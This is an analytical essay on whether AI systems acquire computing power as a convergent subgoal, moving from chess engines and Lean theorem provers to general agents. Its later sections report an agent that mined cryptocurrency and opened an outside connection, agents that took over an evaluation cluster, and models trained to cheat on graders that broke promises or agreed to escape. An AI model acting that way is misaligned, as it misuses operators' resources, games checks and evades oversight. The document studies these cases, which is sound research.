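According to a post in the forum thread *SMP SF Formula*, those matches were played before Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network, which it did in 2020. In a newer test on the same wiki page, Stockfish 14 played the stronger Stockfish 17, first with equal time and then with more. The table shows how many points Stockfish 14 was behind.

| Stockfish 14's time | Balanced openings | Openings that favour one side |
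|---|---|---|
| Same as its opponent's | 72 | 164 |
| 4 times as much | 19 | 88 |
| 8 times as much | 7 | 46 |

From balanced openings, the first two doublings of time gained about 26 points each and the third gained 12. From lopsided openings, each doubling gained about 40 points. Draws probably explain the difference. With eight times the time, 92% of the pairs of games from balanced openings ended level, compared with 49% from lopsided ones. A faster processor may still help an engine find better moves in a balanced game, but better moves rarely change the result if the game was heading for a draw anyway.

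In the forum thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass (2026) estimates that doubling the speed used to add about 70 Elo points and now adds almost nothing for the top engines. "Almost nothing" is probably too low for Stockfish 14, but the gain has shrunk. Blass also guesses that the gain would be larger in a version of chess without draws, which fits the results from lopsided openings.

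Weaker programs still gain a lot. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program for two and a half days on eight graphics processors and tested it with different amounts of search.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

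The last tenfold increase still gained 41 points per doubling. Returns also diminish in Fog of War chess, where players cannot see the whole board. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), a program with an eighth of a second per move scored 56.4% against a copy of itself with a sixteenth. When the program had four seconds and the copy had two, it scored 52.3%.

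Whether better hardware helps depends on which limit the operator sets. Braun fixes the number of searches per move, so a faster machine finishes sooner but plays no better. If the limit is three minutes on the clock, the faster machine searches more positions and probably plays better. Some resources stop helping sooner than others. In the Stockfish tests, reducing the memory for stored positions from 256 to 64 megabytes made no measurable difference in games of about four minutes per side plus a small bonus per move, but reducing it to one megabyte lost 95 points.

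### Games with nothing left to gain

Tic-tac-toe has fewer than 6,000 positions, so a program can store the right move for each of them. It will then never lose, and extra computing power can't improve on that. Checkers is much larger. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team announced that it is a draw if both sides play perfectly, after dozens of computers had worked on it for most of the time since 1989. Before then, more hardware would have helped to find the solution. A program that follows the solution needs enough memory to store it, but more speed would not improve the guaranteed result.

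Even in a solved game, outside resources can raise the score unless the goal is only to get the best guaranteed result. Suppose a tic-tac-toe program is meant to win as often as possible against people who make mistakes. Centre and corner openings both lead to a draw with perfect play, but four of the eight possible replies to a centre opening lose, compared with seven of the eight replies to a corner opening, where only the centre holds the draw. The corner is therefore better against someone who replies at random, but a table that lists both openings as draws does not show this. The program could use further computation, or a record of its opponent's past games, to find out which mistakes that opponent tends to make.

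Parts of chess are solved too. Tablebases are files that give the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. The Stockfish wiki reports that tablebases for up to six pieces added about 15 points to Stockfish 6 but only 3 to Stockfish 15, presumably because the newer engine already played those endings almost perfectly.

### What more computing power is worth to a prover

Theorem provers have more room to improve, because mathematicians can always supply harder theorems. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested it with up to 360,000 times as much computation per problem, measured by the time it would take on a single TPU, Google's chip for machine learning. With the two largest budgets, AlphaProof searched for longer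 and also trained itself on variants of the problem it was trying to solve.

| Average computing power per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the Olympiad problems, each doubling of chip time added between 1.2 and 1.5 percentage points, so the gain per doubling hardly fell across the whole range. But the first doubling took two more minutes of chip time per problem, while the last took 250 more days.

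The benefit also depended on the kind of problem. Hubert and colleagues report that going from the smallest budget to the largest raised the share of Olympiad problems solved from 39% to 76% in number theory, but only from 11% to 20% in combinatorics. There was little left to gain on an easier collection, because AlphaProof already solved 96.3% of it with two minutes per problem.

Newer provers show the same mixture. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists results for Aleph Prover on the 672 problems of PutnamBench. It solved 500 with a spending limit of $100 per problem, 637 with $400 and 668 with $1,400, and its average spending was $23, $54 and $68. If those averages cover all 672 problems, each additional solution cost about $150 at the second limit and $300 at the third. Only four problems remained unsolved, so a higher limit could raise the score very little.

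In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) built a simple loop that keeps a language model working on a Lean proof until a checker accepts it or the budget runs out. On 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 66 with a limit of $25 per problem and 73 with a limit of $150. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 66 with less than $9. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the loop also settled eight of 236 conjectures listed as open, so computing power can still produce new results well beyond competition problems.

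In this comparison, a better model helped more than a larger budget. Similarly, the Stockfish wiki estimates that Stockfish 14 would need about 16 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to match it in longer chess games. A prover whose only goal was to get a theorem proved might therefore do best to hand the problem to a different model and stop running, even though people usually list self-preservation and more computing power together as convergent subgoals.

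### The rule for when to stop thinking

Case B, the budgeted searcher, already has to judge what computing power is worth, because time it spends on one move or lemma is unavailable for the next. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed much of the theory of such choices, called rational metareasoning, in the late 1980s. I. J. Good had proposed the same idea for chess in 1968. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision, minus the value of the time or other resources the computation uses. When no available computation has a positive value, the system should stop computing and act.

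For example, suppose an extra minute on the current move would let an engine choose a better move, raising its chance of winning by 2 percentage points. The minute would also leave less time for a later move, lowering the chance by 1 point. The net gain is 1 point, so the engine should use the minute. If a second extra minute would add 0.8 points and subtract 1.2, the engine should stop after the first.

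*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) applies similar reasoning to human chess players. It uses the time left on a player's clock to estimate how much the player gives up by thinking longer, because each minute matters more when less time remains.

The calculation becomes harder when one computation is useful only together with another. Suppose each extra minute lowers the later chances by 1 point, and it takes two minutes to work out a sacrifice worth 3 points. A program that evaluates one minute at a time calculates a loss of 1 and stops, while a program that evaluates both minutes together calculates a net gain of 1 and continues. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that looking only one step ahead is unsound in general. Their Othello program still decisively beat a standard search that used the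 same evaluation function, while examining significantly fewer positions.

### Asking for more time instead of dividing it

Following the rule leads to a different choice if the engine can get extra time from outside. In the next table, which continues the example, the engine can use its own clock, request free minutes, or request minutes with 0.5 points deducted for each. Each entry is the net gain in winning chances.

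| Extra minute | Gain before costs | From its own clock | Free from outside | At a charge of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Second | 0.8 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Third | 0.3 | −1.2 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Fourth | 0 | −1.8 | 0 | −0.5 |

With only its own clock, the engine takes one extra minute and gains 1 point. When it can request free minutes, it requests three and gains 3.1 points. With the charge, it requests two and gains 1.8 points. Its goal and decision rule are the same in all three cases. Once it can request minutes, its in-domain subgoal of saving time becomes a reason to acquire more time from outside the domain.

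Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, states the two arrangements mathematically. Let L be the loss from making a poor final decision and K the total computing cost. With a fixed budget B, the program minimizes the expected value of L, and K may not exceed B. With a price λ on computing, it minimizes

E[L + λK]

In the first version, a larger B could never worsen the best possible result, but the program has no action that changes B. In the second, the program chooses K itself and continues as long as the expected improvement outweighs what it loses by continuing.

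Tuisov proves that a computation, like the free information in Tarsney's argument, never has a negative expected value before subtracting the resources it uses. But real systems can't always ignore what they learn. Moalla and colleagues varied how many turns a model worked before it condensed its notes and started a fresh context. When they raised the number from ten to 200, the model went from solving 72 problems to 60 on one test, and from 65 to 52 on another. They relate this to evidence that models get worse as their context grows.

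The theory leaves out actions that change the outside world. Thinking for another minute affects only the engine's own decision, but taking over a server may also delay someone else's work. If the price λ covers only electricity, the calculation ignores that delay. This resembles the indifferent region in the resource model, where an agent takes a processor because nothing in its utility function counts against doing so.

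Some provers already use a rule of this kind. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, built one that breaks a theorem into lemmas and decides after each failed attempt whether to try again. It estimates the probability q that the next attempt will succeed and the cost c of that attempt, and tries again only if

q − λc > 0

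A small statistical model trained on earlier runs estimates q from the number of attempts so far, how similar the failed proofs are, and how varied their error messages are. On 85 PutnamBench problems, the rule cut costs by an average of 28.9% compared with a fixed number of attempts, without lowering accuracy.

Rögnvaldsson and colleagues suggest, but do not test, adding an action that switches to a stronger prover. Suppose λ is 0.05, and another attempt by the current model has a 4% chance of success at a cost of 1. The attempt is worth 0.04 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.01, so the prover would give up on this set of lemmas. If a stronger model has a 20% chance at a cost of 3, calling it is worth 0.20 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.05, so the prover would call it. The prover would not need a concept of a computer to do this, because its designers would have supplied the action and a way to estimate its value.

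### What the systems represent

A program whose designers have not supplied such an estimate would have to learn that computing power helps. The chess program Braun describes has little to learn this from. Its network receives 52 grids of numbers that encode the pieces, recent moves and facts such as castling rights. One input, the "halfmove clock", counts moves for a drawing rule, not time. The network's outputs include scores for moves and an estimate of the result. During training, Braun raised the search budget from 300 to 800 visits per move, which should have given the network better examples to learn from. But none of its inputs recorded the budget, so it could not learn to connect the budget with the quality of the examples.

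DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, and its search uses them to work out what each move does. Those rules don't cover the computer it runs on. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, starts without the rules and learns its own model of the game by predicting rewards, good moves and likely results. This model leaves out the computer because no move in its training games affects the hardware.

In AlphaProof, the network that proposes proof steps receives only the current state of the Lean proof, which normally contains nothing about the machine the system runs on. The network may have learned something about computers, because it trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text before it learned to prove theorems. During training, a separate component called the matchmaker decides how much search each problem gets. It starts at 250 simulations and multiplies that number by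 1.17 after each failure, up to 16,000, so a problem reaches the limit after 27 failures in a row.

In that arrangement, failing brings more computing power next time, but this does not reinforce the failure, because the network learns from successful attempts and its reward covers only the steps within one attempt. The matchmaker allocates computing power according to need, but its formula is fixed, so it does not learn to obtain more.

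### Two ways to learn that computing power helps

In his Arbital article on instrumental convergence, Yudkowsky describes two ways a system could come to seek computing power. It could understand that it is a program that does better with more resources, or training could reinforce the behaviour without that understanding.

A system needs very little understanding to learn through reinforcement. Suppose a prover can output a special symbol that doubles its search time, and at first does so at random in half its attempts. It solves 40% of problems with the symbol and 30% without it. If each solution earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.40 with the symbol and 0.35 overall, so training will make the symbol more common. If the designers subtract 0.15 from the reward for each use, the average with the symbol falls to 0.25, below the 0.30 without it, and training will make the symbol rarer.

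Such a prover learns only to produce a symbol that has been followed by success. That would not lead it to rent a server if the symbol stopped working. A system with the understanding Yudkowsky describes could work out that a server, a second processor and a longer deadline might all serve the same purpose.

In 2016, Arbital judged that machine learning systems were well short of this level. That judgment is out of date for general language models, which can explain that they are programs and that a longer search may find more proofs. But this general knowledge is not enough to determine whether more computing power would help with a particular problem, or which limit is holding the model back. On one open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all 16 attempts in Moalla and colleagues' loop ended because Lean reached its time limit. A longer limit might have helped, while a larger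 budget for the model might have achieved nothing.

A model may also stop early even when it has information that more work would help. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 solved 73 of 100 advanced algebra problems in the coding tool Claude Code, using Moalla and colleagues' instructions and Lean tools, and 83 in their own loop. They explain that in Claude Code the model could stop without submitting its proof to the checker, or stop after a rejection, while their loop started another round each time. Their instructions also told the model not to give up just because a problem was open. The loop's designers therefore supplied much of the persistence in these runs, and the model on its own often used less computing power than it could have.

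## What general-purpose agents do when the task is narrow

Claude Opus 4.8, which gave up on some algebra problems it could have solved, is a general model, while AlphaProof and Seed-Prover are dedicated systems trained to write Lean proofs. By 2026, general models, working alone or in teams of agents, were producing many of the leading results in mathematics.

One of these results concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has at most three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the running time of any algorithm for 3-SAT has an exponent at least proportional to *n*. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. An internal Claude research model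 found the core of the algorithm on October 16, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. The result has a formal proof in Lean, and people helped Claude improve the presentation.

General models can also work on one narrow task for a long time. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. *AI #196* reports that Anthropic also used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis to 76,000 lines.

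Case C, the computer-using agent, is a general model with access to a working computer. Unlike a dedicated prover, it knows enough to go beyond its task and can produce the outputs needed to do so. Whether its behaviour stays narrow therefore depends on what it learned in training.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an agent that Alibaba researchers trained to write software and do other tasks with computer tools. A typical training task had a description, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and tests that checked whether the agent had succeeded. The agent issued commands, read the results and tried again, and reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour that led to success.

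Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic occurred while the agent was using tools and running code. They could see in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

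The agent used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, it opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer. Its prompts included no request for either action, and its tasks did not require them.

The timestamps and logs are good evidence that the agent, not an intruder, was responsible, but weaker evidence about why it happened. ROME's makers infer that reinforcement learning can lead an agent to produce unauthorized behaviour spontaneously, and they call the incidents "instrumental side effects". But an instrumental subgoal has to help with the final goal, and the mining diverted computing power from training and raised its cost. Their account doesn't describe the agent using the proceeds. If ROME had rented another server to finish its tests sooner, the case for out-of-domain convergence would be much stronger.

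ROME therefore shows that an agent being trained on ordinary software tasks can use outside resources for a purpose no one requested, but not that the agent did so because resources help with most tasks.

### How an unrewarded habit can spread

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit that earns no reward itself, if the habit tends to occur in attempts that succeed for other reasons. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In a simple version, where each attempt leaves copies in proportion to its reward, the change in how common a trait is equals

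Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

Cov, the covariance, is positive when attempts with the trait tend to earn more than attempts without it.

Suppose an agent starts an unnecessary background program in 10% of its attempts. These attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%, only because the agent also tends to use tools better when it starts extra programs. The average success rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42. After one round of selecting successful attempts, the share with the unnecessary program rises from 10% to 0.06/0.42, or about 14.3%, although the program contributed nothing.

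One experiment tested the idea on a small artificial policy, a table of prompts and possible actions. It kept the reward fixed and varied how common an unrewarded trait was at the start and how strongly the trait correlated with good actions. The Price equation tracked changes in the trait's frequency very closely. When no action had the trait at the start, selection could not make it more or less common.

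ROME's mining might have spread in this way if it went along with a general readiness to use tools, but nobody has shown that it did. Such spreading also wouldn't explain where the first mining commands came from.

### Learning what the grader rewards

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work in training. Meeting the grader's criteria earns the model reward, whereas ROME's mining apparently did not. A model may learn to do the task its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

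Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to distinguish reward-seeking from scoring well for other reasons. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents would not count, because it scored well without representing how it was scored.

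The researchers further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They used documents rather than a statement in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognize it as a test.

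They applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

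The leadership's supposed preference is always the opposite of the grader's. A model that gave both preferences equal weight would show no difference, and one that favoured the leadership's would show a negative difference. In Turner's terms, the late checkpoint was retargetable, because changing its beliefs about the grader redirected its behaviour.

The 87% rate is close to the rate before the extra training, so the documents about finishing the task hardly changed the late checkpoint. Most of the difference came from the other copy, which largely stopped breaking promises after learning that the grader rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty.

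Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding evaluations in which the disagreement was about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the models sided with the grader more as training progressed, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a disagreement between two authorities that were not graders, the models' preference changed comparatively little. This control makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply more responsive to documents of any kind.

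In another experiment, the researchers compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the trained version shifted by 86.

A model asked to repair a program goes beyond the domain of that task when it tries to satisfy a grader, because the grader is not part of the program. The experiments do not determine whether satisfying the grader is a subgoal or has become a final goal, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Reward-seeking differs from gathering resources, since a model can satisfy its grader by formatting its code differently.

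The effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the result does not show what made o3 more responsive to its grader.

### From many situations to many tasks

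If a general model trains on chess, Lean proofs and software repair, extra rooks help in most chess positions but not with the other two tasks. Finding out what the grader accepts or getting more time to think could help with all three. Training on many tasks may therefore favour subgoals that don't belong to any single domain.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for studying such effects. The framework describes the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common, and the researchers checked it against several kinds of reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

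A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model can use a general strategy that works on every kind of task, or tricks that each work on only one kind. Each strategy has a weight that determines how often the model uses it. The general strategy starts with a weight of 0.01, and each trick starts with a weight of 1. A round of training on a task increases the general strategy's weight by 1% and the weight of a trick that works on that task by 2%.

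| Training | Final weight of each trick | Final weight of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rounds on one kind of task | About 400 million | About 210 |
| 100 rounds on each of ten kinds | About 7 | About 210 |

With one kind of task, the task-specific trick easily beats the general strategy. With ten kinds, each trick gets a tenth of the practice, while the general strategy gets as much as before and ends up well ahead, even though it was much rarer at first and improved more slowly in each round.

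*Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in a more detailed toy model. Even if reasoning about reward is less likely at the start, more varied training can make it dominant by the end. On a log-log plot of initial likelihood against training variety, the boundary between where this reasoning becomes dominant and where it doesn't is almost a straight line.

All this depends on whether practice in one environment strengthens the same strategy in the others. In the calculation, the general strategy has a single weight for all ten kinds of task. If the model instead learned to study graders separately for chess, proofs and software, each version would get only 100 rounds, and the general strategy would lose its advantage.

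Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, distinguishes between what training selects for and how likely a pattern of thought was in the first place. Its post *Fitness-Seekers* argues that widely applicable patterns might win because training reinforces them in more circumstances. The post adds that more elaborate plans might not, because a model that seeks reward only to further a long-term plan needs an extra reasoning step to connect the two. If training never uses that step, the model may lose it.

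This reasoning connects the two ranges in Bostrom's definition of a convergent subgoal, the range of final goals and the range of situations. If proving theorems and repairing software count as different final goals, varied training can select for subgoals that help with many goals, just as chess training selects for subgoals that help in many positions. The resulting agent could then pursue those subgoals in a new narrow task, even one where they don't help.

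According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the leading laboratories are currently betting on training with millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different environments. Such varied training does not necessarily teach agents to seek computing power. As with AlphaZero, training cannot reinforce that behaviour if nothing the agent does ever gets it more computing power. In that case, the habits that help in every environment may be ordinary ones, such as reading instructions carefully or checking an answer before submitting it.

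### Persistence, imitation and faulty tasks

Some unrequested behaviour may come from an agent trying too hard to finish. Suppose a prover's search keeps running out of memory. A persistent agent might try a smaller search, then a different method, then a larger machine it hadn't been told it could use. It could do this without any lasting interest in machines, and it would stop looking for them once the proof was done.

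In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation, in an incident known as the Hugging Face hack. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, holds that current training produces models that want high scores, and compares the incident to how an attempted AI takeover would unfold. According to Christiano, the main differences were that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Persistence on one task or a general desire for high scores could explain the takeover of the cluster, but under the two explanations the agents would behave differently after getting the score, or in a task without one.

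Imitation explains ROME's mining better than excessive persistence does, because the mining did nothing to finish the task. ROME learned from about a million software repositories, terminal sessions on developer forums, and some 300 billion tokens of behaviour generated by stronger models. People often write about mining software and run it on computers with graphics processors, so an agent could reproduce mining commands without any plan for the money. If imitation was the cause, ROME should also have mined at least occasionally before reinforcement learning began. The makers' account of the incident does not compare ROME's behaviour before and after that point.

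Training a model on a narrow task can also bring out a much wider pattern from human writing, even when seeking resources has nothing to do with it. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work by Owain Evans and colleagues in which a model that learned to give birds their 19th-century names then began to express 19th-century opinions on other subjects, such as the place of women.

Imitation can also make an agent do less. In a 2026 post about an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic reports that Claude was sceptical of its own finding and reached the result after some encouraging prompts. A perfectly consistent maximizer of theorems would not need encouragement, but Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned from its training that open problems are difficult and that AI has limits.

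Faulty tasks are another possible cause. ROME's developers warn that badly written tests and ambiguous instructions can reward wrong solutions, which teaches an agent to exploit the evaluation. They tried to remove such cases with automatic filters and expert checks. If a task says only "make all the tests pass", an agent that edits the tests follows the instruction as written but not its intent. This could explain a good deal of cheating, but again not the mining, which didn't help the agent pass any tests.

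Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, to see what faulty tasks do to a model. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated and hacked on many other graded tasks. The habit carried over from one task to another, as we would expect from the argument about varied training, but the researchers had chosen the training tasks because they were faulty.

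### Where agents stayed within the task

On alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, Hacker Opus did no worse than the regular version of Claude. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape to the open internet when someone tried to persuade it. But the researchers could get it to do both when they said they would grade its response and made a grader clearly visible.

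Training on graded tasks had therefore given Hacker Opus a habit of cheating that extended beyond any one task but not to all of its behaviour. Under Bostrom's thesis, we would expect a wider effect if the model had adopted resources or freedom as subgoals for nearly everything it did. The result is less reassuring for theorem proving, where the agent usually knows that a checker will accept or reject its work. A proof task is more like the settings in which Hacker Opus cheated than the conversations in which it behaved well.

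Behaviour in tests can also look worse than behaviour in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares test cases with similar situations in production, where agents do real work. Models that often engaged in metagaming, which means reasoning about how someone might be testing or scoring them, respected warnings more often in production than in the tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference is partly due to how a model interprets the purpose of a test. For example, a model may try to get around a warning it interprets as part of a puzzle, but would obey the same warning on a customer's server.

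The tests were still informative, because models that did better on them also tended to do better in production. But an agent that leaves its task in a test may be responding to the test itself, so counting such cases can overestimate how often it would do the same in ordinary work.

Claude Opus 4.8 tended to stop early in Moalla and colleagues' experiments, which is a more everyday example of restraint. An agent that treated computing power as valuable for every task would probably use at least what it already had.
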